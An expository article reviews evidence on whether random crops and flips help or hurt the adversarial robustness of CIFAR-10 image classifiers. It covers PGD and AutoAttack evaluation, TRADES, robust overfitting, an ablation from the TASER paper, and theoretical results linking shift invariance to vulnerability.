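# Data augmentation and adversarial robustness: does removing crops and flips help or hurt?

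## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and standard augmentation

Data augmentation means training a model on altered copies of its training examples. For image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, the usual alterations are random crops and random left-right flips. Researchers disagree about whether this standard augmentation makes a classifier harder or easier to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. Some report that removing crops and flips makes a classifier easier to fool, some argue that augmentation itself does, and others hold that the effect depends on the type and amount of augmentation.

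Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, split into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1.

### Adversarial examples and how to count them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a definition that a computer can check. If a classifier correctly assigns an image x to class c, then another image z is an adversarial example for x when z is a valid image, the classifier's highest score on z goes to a class other than c, and the distance between x and z is at most ε. The number ε is the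 perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker is allowed to make.

The meaning of a budget depends on how distance is measured, usually by the L∞ or L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 values by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common L2 budget is 128/255, or about 0.5. This allows only 2.3 steps per value if the change is spread evenly over the image, but an attacker can also concentrate it on a handful of pixels and change those by much more than an L∞ budget allows. A score under one norm therefore doesn't predict the score under the other.

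Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Some papers instead report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy if the attacker can leave an image unchanged. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so the robust accuracy measured with it overstates the model's robustness.

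### PGD and AutoAttack

The standard way to look for adversarial examples is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the model's loss, the number that training pushes down. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. A PGD attacker holds the model fixed and changes the image so as to push the loss up:

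1. Start from a random change δ₀ inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives the direction in which each value should move to raise the loss.
3. Move every value a small step α in that direction.
4. Cut back any change that now exceeds the budget.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

For an L∞ budget, with f the model, L the loss and y the correct label, one round is

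δₖ₊₁ = Π( δₖ + α · sign( ∇L( f(x + δₖ), y ) ) )

where Π is the cutting back, or projection. Small steps help because the gradient is reliable only close to the point where one computes it. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, train with ten steps of 2/255 against a budget of 8/255, which is enough to cross from one edge of the allowed range to the other.

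In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave a reason to trust this procedure. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would find much better adversarial examples.

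PGD turned out to be less dependable in practice. Croce and Hein traced its failures partly to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient can round to exactly zero, leaving the attacker with no direction to follow. They found this problem in one published CIFAR-10 defence, whose robust accuracy was 79.67% under an improved PGD on the cross-entropy loss but only 40.22% under a broader set of attacks.

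That broader set is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, one of them using a loss that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled; FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the model's decision; and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under all four. The settings are fixed, so researchers can't tune the test, knowingly or not, to favour their own model. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, with a drop of more than ten points for 13 of them. AutoAttack has since become the standard test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an AutoAttack result for every defence, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically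 Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) counted more than 120 models there.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the average loss on unattacked images small. Adversarial training makes the average loss on attacked images small. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of the average, over (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

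The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, which PGD solves approximately, and the trainer's problem is the outer minimum. In practice, each training step takes a batch of images, runs PGD against the current model, and updates the parameters on the attacked images with their true labels. The next step needs fresh attacks because the model has changed. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put adversarial training at typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way had a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04% when Croce and Hein attacked it with AutoAttack at 8/255.

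Zhang and colleagues proposed a variant called TRADES. They began by splitting robust error into two parts. One is the share of images that the model gets wrong even without an attack. The other is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, so that a permitted change can push them across. TRADES has a separate term for each:

min over θ of the average of [ L( f(x; θ), y ) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( f(x + δ; θ), f(x; θ) ) ]

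Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. Plain adversarial training trains the model to give the attacked image its correct label. TRADES applies the label only to the clean image, and penalises the model when its prediction on the attacked image differs from its prediction on the clean one. The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a fairly small network. They measured 87.01% clean accuracy and 44.68% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at β = 1, and 81.72% and 50.64% at β = 5.

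### Robust overfitting and early stopping

In ordinary training, a network usually keeps improving on test images, or at least does not get worse, however long it is trained. In adversarial training, robust test accuracy can fall late in training, which is called robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked the robust test error throughout. The error reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates). It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the model was still improving on attacked training images.

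It occurs with other datasets and norms too. At the same L∞ budget, Rice and colleagues saw robust error on CIFAR-100, a version of the task with a hundred classes, rise from a low of 71.9% to 78.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5% at a budget of 4/255. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 128/255, it rose less, from 28.4% to 31.1%. Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor larger networks prevented the increase.

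The remedy they recommended is early stopping, which means keeping the parameters from the point in training where robust accuracy was highest. Choosing that point by looking at the test images would be a form of cheating, so they set aside 1,000 training images for the purpose. With a small network this gave 46.9% robust test error, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint they could have picked with the test set in view. Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best checkpoint on the test set, reached 42.3% robust error, slightly better than the 43.4% published for TRADES with the same architecture and attack. (Gowal and colleagues later applied early stopping to both and found TRADES about one point ahead.)

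This problem affects any test of augmentation, because the size of an effect can depend on which checkpoint the experimenters report. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, trained a small network with crops and flips and measured 48.21% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and 42.46% at the last. They compared seven augmentation schemes on that network, and the robust accuracies at the best checkpoints were all within about 2.5 points of one another.

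Another common aid is weight averaging, which means evaluating a running average of the model's parameters during training instead of their final values. It tends to raise robust accuracy, but Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that robust overfitting can still occur in an averaged model.

### What crops and flips do to a photograph

The standard recipe on CIFAR-10, as Gowal and colleagues describe it, pads each image by 4 pixels on every side, randomly crops it back to 32 × 32, and flips it horizontally at random. The padded image is 40 × 40, so the crop window has 9 possible positions horizontally and 9 vertically. This gives 81 possible crops, and flips double these to 162 views, including the original image. The most extreme crops lose 4 rows and 4 columns, keeping 28 × 28 of the original pixels, or 77%. Training for 200 epochs (full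 passes through the training set) uses each image 200 times and, if all views are equally likely, covers about 115 of its 162 views on average.

Crops and flips encourage invariance, which means giving the same output for a shifted or mirrored input. The images they produce don't resemble adversarial examples, because shifting a photograph by a single pixel changes many values by far more than 8/255 wherever the picture contains an edge. Whether this invariance helps or harms resistance to tiny, worst-case changes doesn't follow from the definitions, so it has to be tested by experiment.

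Stronger augmentation goes beyond crops and flips. Cutout blanks out a randomly placed patch of the image. Mixup blends two whole images and their labels in the same proportions. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. AutoAugment applies combinations of basic changes, such as rotations and colour shifts, selected by an automatic search.

The measured benefit of AutoAugment also depends on the attack used. An earlier group reported that it greatly improved the robustness of adversarially trained models. Li and Spratling reproduced the improvement under PGD, but most of it disappeared under AutoAttack. Accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training with AutoAugment was 48.71%, half a point above the best checkpoint with plain crops and flips.

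### Two questions that need separate answers

Augmentation may affect robustness differently in ordinary training and adversarial training. Ordinary training does not optimize against attacks, so any effect on robustness is a side effect of learning from more varied images. Adversarial training applies crops and flips first and then uses PGD to attack the altered images, so augmentation changes the examples on which the model learns to resist attack. Augmentation can also change how badly the model overfits.

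Augmentation probably affects ordinary and adversarial training differently. Cutout, Mixup and CutMix all do well in ordinary training, but Rebuffi and colleagues cited three earlier papers, including one by Rice and colleagues, that found no gain in robustness from such methods in adversarial training. Earlier work on ordinary training also recommended making augmentation as varied and as hard as possible, but Li and Spratling found that augmentation that was too hard lowered both clean and robust accuracy in their adversarial training runs.

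### Confounds and interactions

Confounds and interactions are recurring problems in this literature. A confound is a factor that could explain a result because it differs between the conditions being compared or because the experimenters fixed it at an unrepresentative value. An interaction occurs when the effect of one change depends on whether another change is also present. The robust accuracies below are invented.

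| | No augmentation | Crops and flips |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline method | 40% | 48% |
| New method | 46% | 47% |

Suppose a team trains a new method with crops and flips, compares it with a baseline trained without them, and reports a gain of 7 points (47% against 40%). Augmentation is a confound here, since it alone raises the baseline by 8 points. Training both methods with the same augmentation removes the confound. However, the table also shows an interaction, because the new method gains 6 points without augmentation but loses 1 point with it. More careful experiments would not remove this interaction, which is a property of how the two changes combine. If the team left augmentation out of every run, the comparison would be fair, but it would still mislead readers who train with crops and flips. It would not mislead them if the new method added 6 points both with and without augmentation.

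*TASER* (2026) adds a penalty to TRADES that makes the model's output smoother, and tests it on CIFAR-10. Without augmentation, the penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy by 7.4 points. With crops and flips, it lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 12.2 points. The paper presents the unaugmented gains as a proof of concept in a restricted setting. In the same experiments, TRADES without the penalty had 22.0% robust accuracy with no augmentation and 34.4% with crops and flips.

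## The case that removing crops and flips lowers robustness

The argument is that removing crops and flips worsens a shortage of training data. A network needs more training images to resist attacks than to classify unmodified images, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. Crops and flips add variety by shifting and mirroring each image. Without them, the network trains on the same 50,000 images in every epoch and can learn to resist attacks on those images in a way that helps little on new ones.

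### Why adversarial training needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, adversarially trained a large network on CIFAR-10 until it fit the attacked training images completely. Its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%, although its clean accuracy was about 87%. The network was therefore large enough to resist attacks on the training images, but this robustness mostly failed to carry over to new ones. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the same procedure gave about 90% robust accuracy, with a fairly small gap between training and test images.

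To work out how much data robustness requires, they analysed an artificial problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d numbers:

x = y · θ + σ · g

Here θ is the centre of the positive class, g is Gaussian noise, and σ sets its strength. The length of θ is √d, so a typical entry has a size of about 1. The noise strength σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). The learner has to estimate θ from n labelled examples.

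A single example is enough for ordinary classification. The learner computes w = y · x from that example and classifies each new input by the sign of its dot product with w. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this rule misclassifies at most 1% of inputs. When d is large, each entry of w contains more noise than signal, but the noise is random and largely cancels when the dot product adds up all d terms.

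An attacker can prevent this cancellation by moving each entry of x by ε in the harmful direction, which is determined by the sign of the matching entry of w. The damage is ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. With one example, that sum is roughly d^(5/4), while the signal is only about d, so the attack succeeds once ε is larger than about d^(−1/4). Averaging over n examples divides the noise in w by √n, so the rule withstands the attack when n is at least a constant times ε²√d.

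Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learning method can do much better. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every method has an expected robust error of almost 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. With so few examples, the coordinates of the best available estimate of θ are all smaller than ε. The attacker can therefore subtract that estimate from positive inputs and add it to negative ones, which leaves the learner unable to tell the classes apart.

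For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for robust classification grows roughly as √d, while ordinary classification still needs one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55. The theorems don't specify the constants, and photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so this figure isn't a forecast for CIFAR-10.

The size of the penalty also depends on the data. In a second artificial problem, every entry is either +1 or −1, so rounding each entry undoes any attack with a budget below 1, and a single example is again enough. MNIST images are similar because they are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding step to the network greatly reduced the number of them that robust training needed. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

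Experiments with smaller training sets agree with the general result. Schmidt and colleagues trained on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. They needed many more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy, and on SVHN clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. However, Li and Spratling cite two papers with proofs that more data can hurt adversarial training in certain simplified settings. They also note that very large additions of training images have improved both clean and robust accuracy in practice.

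### How much variety crops and flips supply

The average of about 115 views per photograph in 200 epochs comes from multiplying the 162 possible views by the chance that any one of them turns up at least once:

162 × (1 − (161/162)²⁰⁰) ≈ 115

With crops and flips, the training set yields about 5.75 million different pictures, compared with 50,000 without them. The original is one of 162 possible views of each photograph, so about 29% of the training photographs never appear in their original position. Adversarial training generates new attacks at every step even without augmentation, but all 200 attacked copies of a photograph then lie within 8/255 of the original.

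These 5.75 million pictures are far less useful than 5.75 million separate photographs would be. The theorems assume independent examples, and the lower bound covers every method that starts from n examples, including one that first makes altered copies of them. So in the Gaussian problem, augmentation can't reduce the number of examples needed. Augmentation can help only if it adds a fact about the classes that isn't already in the examples, such as the fact that a mirrored horse is still a horse.

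Suppose we change the Gaussian problem slightly so that the learner knows θ stays the same under mirroring. Each example then measures almost every entry of θ twice, once on each side, with separate noise. Averaging the example with its mirror image halves the variance of the noise, just as a second example would.

A shifted or mirrored photograph adds less information than a new one because it still shows the same animal in the same light, against the same background. Most of what was unrepresentative about the original remains. If m views share a fraction ρ of their noise variance, averaging them gives the precision of m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent examples. For 115 views, this is about 9 examples if ρ is 0.1 and slightly less than 2 if ρ is 0.5. These values of ρ are only illustrative, and a deep network does more than take averages, so the size of the benefit has to be measured in experiments.

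### The TASER ablation

*TASER*, by Michał Kozyra and Gesine Reinert, includes an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time to find out what each contributes. They used TRADES to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with no augmentation, with flips alone, and with flips and padded crops, and repeated all three runs with their own regulariser, the smoothing penalty described earlier. Each run used β = 6, a ten-step training attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the Adam optimiser. The paper specifies 200 epochs of training. They tested the models at the same budget with AutoAttack and with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs on randomly altered copies of the image.

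| Augmentation | Regulariser | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 67.2% | 22.0% | 33.0% |
| Flips | No | 72.3% | 28.7% | 42.0% |
| Crops and flips | No | 74.1% | 34.4% | 49.0% |
| None | Yes | 65.9% | 29.4% | 40.0% |
| Flips | Yes | 65.4% | 30.0% | 48.0% |
| Crops and flips | Yes | 61.9% | 25.7% | 38.0% |

In plain TRADES, removing crops and flips lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 12.4 points and clean accuracy by 6.9 points. The drop in clean accuracy explains only part of the drop in robustness. Of the images the model classified correctly before the attack, it still classified about 46% correctly under AutoAttack when trained with crops and flips, but only 33% when trained without them.

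The gains aren't proportional to the number of views. Adding flips gave each photograph one extra view and raised robust accuracy by 6.7 points. Adding crops then increased the number of views from 2 to about 115 (assuming the usual 4-pixel padding) and raised accuracy by a further 5.7 points. This is roughly what we would expect if most of the extra views are near-duplicates.

With the regulariser, removing both crops and flips raised robust accuracy from 25.7% to 29.4%, so removing augmentation did not always lower robustness in this experiment. The regulariser raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.4 points without augmentation but by only 1.3 points with flips alone, and it lowered accuracy with crops and flips. However, no regularised model did as well as plain TRADES with crops and flips.

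Kozyra and Reinert suspect a mismatch between the regulariser and the augmented images. Its penalty depends on the score, the direction in which a small change would make an image more typical of the training data. They estimated the score with a ready-made diffusion model, a type of image generator, which they didn't train further. This estimate may have been wrong for cropped and mirrored images, causing the penalty to smooth the classifier in the wrong places. They acknowledge that the experiment can't separate this explanation from an effect of the optimisation or of the penalty's strength.

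The result for flips gives some reason to doubt that mismatch fully explains the effect. A mirrored photograph has no blank border and looks like any other photograph, so the diffusion model should handle it about as well as the original. Yet adding flips alone removed most of the regulariser's benefit and increased the drop in clean accuracy it caused from 1.3 to 6.9 points. The penalty's strength suited unaugmented training but may have been too high once the images became more varied.

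### How far to trust the 12-point gap

The same paper reports another unaugmented TRADES run with the same stated settings. Its accuracy was lower than the other run's under AutoAttack (18.9% vs. 22.0%) but higher under SPSA (35.8% vs. 33.0%). Since nominally identical runs differed by about 3 points, small effects here are weak evidence.

Some of that difference may come from the choice of test images. In the comparison that includes the 18.9% run, every AutoAttack score is a multiple of 0.1 points, while the clean accuracies are not. Testing robustness on 1,000 images would produce this pattern, and the published confidence intervals for robust accuracy are about as wide as that sample size would make them. The standard error of the 18.9% score would then be about 1.2 points. These intervals cover only uncertainty about test images, not how much the results would change if the models were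 retrained. In the augmentation ablation, all six SPSA scores are whole percentages, so they were probably either rounded or measured on about 100 images, and they deserve little weight.

The paper is also inconsistent about how the 18.9% model was trained. An earlier version describes the augmentation for these runs as standard crops and flips, while the current version describes the runs as unaugmented. The current description is more plausible because the model's clean accuracy was 67.1%, almost the same as the 67.2% of the unaugmented model in the ablation and 7 points below the model with crops and flips.

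Even so, the 12.4-point gap is four times the difference between the two unaugmented runs, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The separate contributions of flips and crops are less certain, and the one-point difference between them is too small to rank them.

A more serious concern is that the augmented baseline is weak. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained a similar network, a PreAct-ResNet-18, using TRADES with crops and flips. Under AutoAttack, they measured 49.32% at the best checkpoint and 46.32% at the last, with clean accuracy above 82% at both. The corresponding model in the TASER ablation reached 34.4%, which is 12 to 15 points lower. Something else about the training recipe therefore mattered about as much as augmentation did.

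The optimisers are an obvious possible explanation. Tack and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Their weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, was five times stronger than Kozyra and Reinert's. A training recipe with less protection against overfitting may depend more on augmentation, in which case the loss would be smaller than 12.4 points under one with more protection. That figure should not be treated as the general effect of leaving out crops and flips.

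### Learning curves without augmentation

Tack and colleagues also removed crops and flips, separately and together, but used plain adversarial training instead of TRADES. They measured robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack throughout training. Each removal lowered robust accuracy and made robust overfitting worse. With no augmentation, robust accuracy increased only during the first 5% of training, or about the first 10 of 200 epochs.

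Even with crops and flips, the plain adversarially trained model in the main experiments fell from 47.63% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint to 40.43% at its last.

The early peak in the unaugmented run also limits how much early stopping can help. Choosing the best checkpoint avoids the long decline that follows, but that checkpoint comes from about epoch 10, long before the first learning rate cut at epoch 100. In the augmented run, that cut produces a jump in robust accuracy.

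Li and Spratling also included training without augmentation in an experiment on the variety of transformations. They increased the number of available transformations from zero to ten, keeping their difficulty roughly equal, and applied one at random to each image. As the number of available transformations grew, final robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack rose and the gap between the best and last checkpoints shrank.

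Another of their comparisons bears more directly on crops. In one condition, the network trained on images with the same region cropped out and moved to the same place every time. In the other, the crop's position and new location varied at random. Varying the crops greatly reduced robust overfitting, and final robust and clean accuracy were both higher at almost every crop size. Since both conditions removed the same amount of content, variety must account for the difference. This is the best evidence for the mechanism behind this view, and it doesn't depend on the weak baseline in the TASER ablation. Its main limitation is that it emphasizes final accuracy, which benefits most from any reduction in overfitting.

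Early stopping might shrink the TASER gap, but it is unclear by how much, because Kozyra and Reinert don't state which checkpoint they evaluated in the ablation. If they had already selected the best checkpoints, the gap would stay at 12.4 points. They also don't state how many times they trained each model.

If the TASER results come from the last checkpoints, early stopping would probably help both models, and the unaugmented one more. Tack and colleagues' TRADES model with crops and flips was 3 points better at its best checkpoint than at its last. If early stopping also added 3 points to the augmented TASER baseline, it would have to add more than 15 to the unaugmented model to close the gap. Among models trained with crops and flips on CIFAR-10, the largest difference Tack and colleagues found between the best and last checkpoints was 7.2 points. Unaugmented models overfit more than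 these, so early stopping could remove a large part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

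## The case that augmentation weakens robustness

Crops and flips supply extra training images, but they also teach a classifier to give the same answer wherever an object appears. The argument against them is that such a classifier can't base its decision on a few particular pixels. It has to use many pixels, and an attacker can change each of them slightly so that the effects add up.

### A linear classifier that ignores position

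Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, worked through this argument for linear classifiers, which multiply each pixel value by a weight and add up the results:

s(x) = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ + … + w_d · x_d + b

The sign of the score s(x) determines the class. The L2 distance from an image to the decision boundary is |s(x)| divided by the L2 norm of the weights. An attacker needs an L2 budget of at least that distance to change the class.

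Their analysis uses circular shifts, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. Shifting an image has the same effect on its score as shifting the weights in the opposite direction. If no shift of any image changes the decision, the shifted weights must have the same decision boundary as the original ones. Both sets of weights also have the same length, so they must be identical, which is possible only if every pixel has the same weight. The classifier can then use only the sum of an image's pixel values.

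The theorem that Singla and colleagues proved requires only that the classifier be right on every shift of the training images, which is a weaker condition than complete invariance. An image's average score over all its shifts depends on the weights only through their mean. If the weights are unequal, some shifts score worse than this average. For a weight vector of a given length, the mean is largest when all the weights are equal. Equal weights therefore leave the widest gap between the classes.

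Their example has two training images, a white dot and a black dot, each on a grey background. Grey pixels have value 0, the white dot +a and the black dot −a. If the dot always occupies the same pixel, the best linear classifier uses only that pixel. The attacker has to erase the whole dot, so the L2 distance to the boundary is a. If the dot can appear at any of the d pixels, the best classifier gives each pixel a weight of 1/√d, and the distance is a/√d. The attacker reaches the boundary by lowering every pixel by a/d for the white dot, or raising every pixel by the same amount for the black one. In a single-channel 32 × 32 image, d is 1,024, so the distance is 32 times smaller than for the fixed dot.

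With padded crops, a dot well away from the border can end up in 81 positions. The best linear classifier weights those 81 pixels equally and ignores the rest, which makes the distance a/9. Singla and colleagues did not consider this case. The middle row below and all the L∞ distances are calculated from their toy model, not measured on a real classifier.

| Positions the dot can take | L2 distance | L∞ distance |
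|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed dot) | a | a |
| 81 (padded crops) | a/9 | a/81 |
| 1,024 (all circular shifts) | a/32 | a/1,024 |

Flips can double the 81 positions to 162, which reduces the L2 distance to about a/12.7. For a white dot on mid-grey, a is 127.5 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. An L∞ attacker needs all 127.5 steps to defeat the fixed-dot classifier. Defeating the one that allows for crops takes only 1.6 steps, which is within the usual budget of 8.

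### Whether networks behave like the linear classifier

Invariance alone doesn't make the distance shrink as the image grows. A rule that finds the pixel furthest from grey and classifies the image by whether that pixel is light or dark also ignores position, but it isn't linear. To defeat it, an attacker has to dim the dot to half its strength and create an equally strong dot of the opposite colour somewhere else. This requires an L2 change of a/√2, whatever the size of the image. The argument against augmentation therefore holds only if trained networks learn something closer to the sum of the pixels than to this rule.

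Singla and colleagues proved the premise for two-layer networks of infinite width, for which the result of training has an exact formula. They trained the networks on a single image and its negative. A fully connected network, in which every hidden unit receives every pixel, keeps a distance to the boundary that doesn't depend on the size of the image. The convolutional network they analysed slides the same small filters over every position, then averages the responses over the whole image. It classifies by the sum of the pixels, as the linear classifier does.

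Networks of ordinary size, which don't meet the proof's assumptions, gave the same pattern on the dot images. With a = 1, an attacker needed an L2 change close to 1 to fool the fully connected network and about 1/√d to fool the convolutional one.

### Experiments on real images

Singla and colleagues measured a network's invariance by its shift consistency, the percentage of cases in which a random shift leaves its prediction unchanged. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, they compared convolutional networks designed to be fully shift-invariant with fully connected networks, whose consistency was 16% to 21%. Both types had similar clean accuracy, but the fully connected networks were more robust to ten-step PGD attacks in both L2 and L∞, especially at large perturbations.

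Their most controlled experiment varied the invariance of a single network design, trained on MNIST with 1,000 filters, each as large as the whole image. Without padding, a filter fits in only one position, which makes the network fully connected. Padding the image with wrapped-round copies of its edges gives the filters more positions and makes the network more invariant. Consistency rose from about 18% with no padding to 38% with 20 pixels and 98% with 28 pixels, and the more invariant networks were less robust.

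On larger tasks, they had to compare existing architectures. On CIFAR-10, several versions of ResNet, a deep convolutional design, had consistencies above 75%. AlexNet, an older convolutional network, had 34.8%, and a sparse fully connected network had 29.2%. AlexNet and the fully connected network had lower clean accuracy than the ResNets, but lost accuracy much more slowly as the attack grew stronger. On ImageNet, two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, had consistencies of 78.1% and 83.5%. They were much more robust than two ResNets with consistencies of 87.2% and 88.3%.

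These comparisons are weaker evidence than the padding experiment. AlexNet differs from a ResNet in depth, filter size and much else, and any of those differences could affect robustness. The gaps in consistency between transformers and ResNets are also small compared with the gaps on CIFAR-10. Ten steps of PGD from one random start is a modest attack, which can overstate the robustness of some architectures more than others.

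None of these experiments compares training with and without crops. Singla and colleagues link shift invariance to augmentation by pointing out that training a shift-invariant network resembles training a fully connected one on every shifted copy of every image. This resemblance is loose for standard augmentation, because their invariant networks treat all circular shifts exactly alike, while crops only encourage similar answers within 4 pixels of the original position. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 are also usually convolutional, so they have much of their invariance before any augmentation. The toy calculation starts from a classifier with no invariance, so it probably overstates what crops add.

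Invariance can improve robustness on some data. Singla and colleagues built two artificial datasets whose inputs were lists of 2,000 numbers. In the first, each class contained random vectors at right angles to one another. With 50 vectors per class, the average L2 distance to an adversarial example was 0.113 for a fully connected network and 0.033 for a convolutional one. In the second, each class contained sine and cosine waves of particular frequencies, and the convolutional network was more robust, with an average distance of 0.272 compared with 0.129 for the fully connected network.

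This difference arises because a shifted sine wave is a combination of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, both of which already belong to its class, so making the network invariant to shifts adds no new directions. Shifted copies of a random vector, however, point in up to 2,000 new directions. In a third dataset, Singla and colleagues varied the gap between the classes separately from the number of directions, and found that the gap predicted robustness better. They offer this explanation tentatively. If it is right, crops should do the most harm when classes are distinguished by fine detail at fixed positions, and little harm when they are distinguished by broad patterns that hardly change when shifted by 4 pixels.

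### When shifts and pixel changes call for different features

A second theoretical argument doesn't assume a linear classifier. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied a task in which the features that resist L∞ attacks are the ones that a shift can displace. The label y is +1 or −1, and an input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

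x₀ = y + noise of standard deviation 1/α

xᵢ = y · α/√d + noise of standard deviation 1, for i = 1, …, d

The strong feature and the sum of the weak ones are equally informative. With α = 2, either is enough to classify about 97.7% of inputs correctly, so choosing one over the other does not improve clean accuracy.

A classifier that has to resist attacks, however, should rely on x₀. The L∞ budget is 2α/√d, twice the average signal in each weak feature, so an attacker can turn every weak feature into evidence for the wrong class but can barely alter x₀ when d is large.

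The second attacker rotates or shifts the image. Rearranging the weak features achieves nothing because they are interchangeable, so the attacker gains only by moving x₀ to another position. Tramèr and Boneh allow N positions, for example 49 for shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction. A value near 1 is common among weak features with noise of standard deviation 1, so a classifier can't tell which position holds x₀. In the dot example it could, because the background there has no noise. A classifier that resists this attacker should ignore all N positions and add up the remaining weak features, which the L∞ attacker can reverse.

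Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier faces this conflict. The average of its error rates under the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an average error of exactly 1/2, so for large N the two kinds of robustness nearly exclude each other. The theorem assumes an attacker who picks the worst shift, whereas augmentation shifts images at random. Random shifts should still push a classifier toward the same tradeoff on this task, because x₀ would be in any given position for only one training image in N.

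The conflict was much milder on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh trained large ResNets against L∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255, against shifts of up to 3 pixels combined with rotations of up to 30°, and against both. They tested each on 1,000 images.

| Trained against | Accuracy under L∞ attack | Accuracy under the worse of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 71.0% | 8.7% |
| Shifts and rotations only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
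| The worse of the two for each image | (not used here) | 65.7% |

The network trained against both attacks came within about 5 points of the 71.0% that would be the ceiling if there were no conflict. Its remaining shortfall may not come from incompatible features either. It classified all of its attacked training images correctly, so it could resist both attacks on those images, but this resistance did not carry over to new ones. A shortage of training data would also produce this pattern.

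Saliency maps in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (Sun, Li and Lin, 2021) also support the idea that the two kinds of training favour different features. These maps show how strongly a network's output reacts to each pixel. On photographs of everyday objects from Caltech-256, networks trained against PGD reacted to relatively few pixels, mostly along the outlines of objects. Networks trained against rotations and shifts reacted to many more, spread smoothly over the image, as expected from the argument about spreading the decision.

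In Sun and colleagues' experiments, strengthening PGD training tended to reduce robustness to rotations and shifts, but it increased robustness to small local distortions of the image on all three datasets. Crops shift the whole image, so they belong with the rotations and shifts.

### Training with larger and larger rotations

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) tested augmentation directly in *Can we have it all?* by widening the range of random rotations during training, from none up to ±180°. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, wider ranges made the networks more consistent under rotation but less robust to L∞ attacks, and wider random shifts had a similar effect. The pattern also held for networks with rotation symmetry built into their filters. Conversely, adversarial training with larger perturbations made networks less consistent under rotations and shifts.

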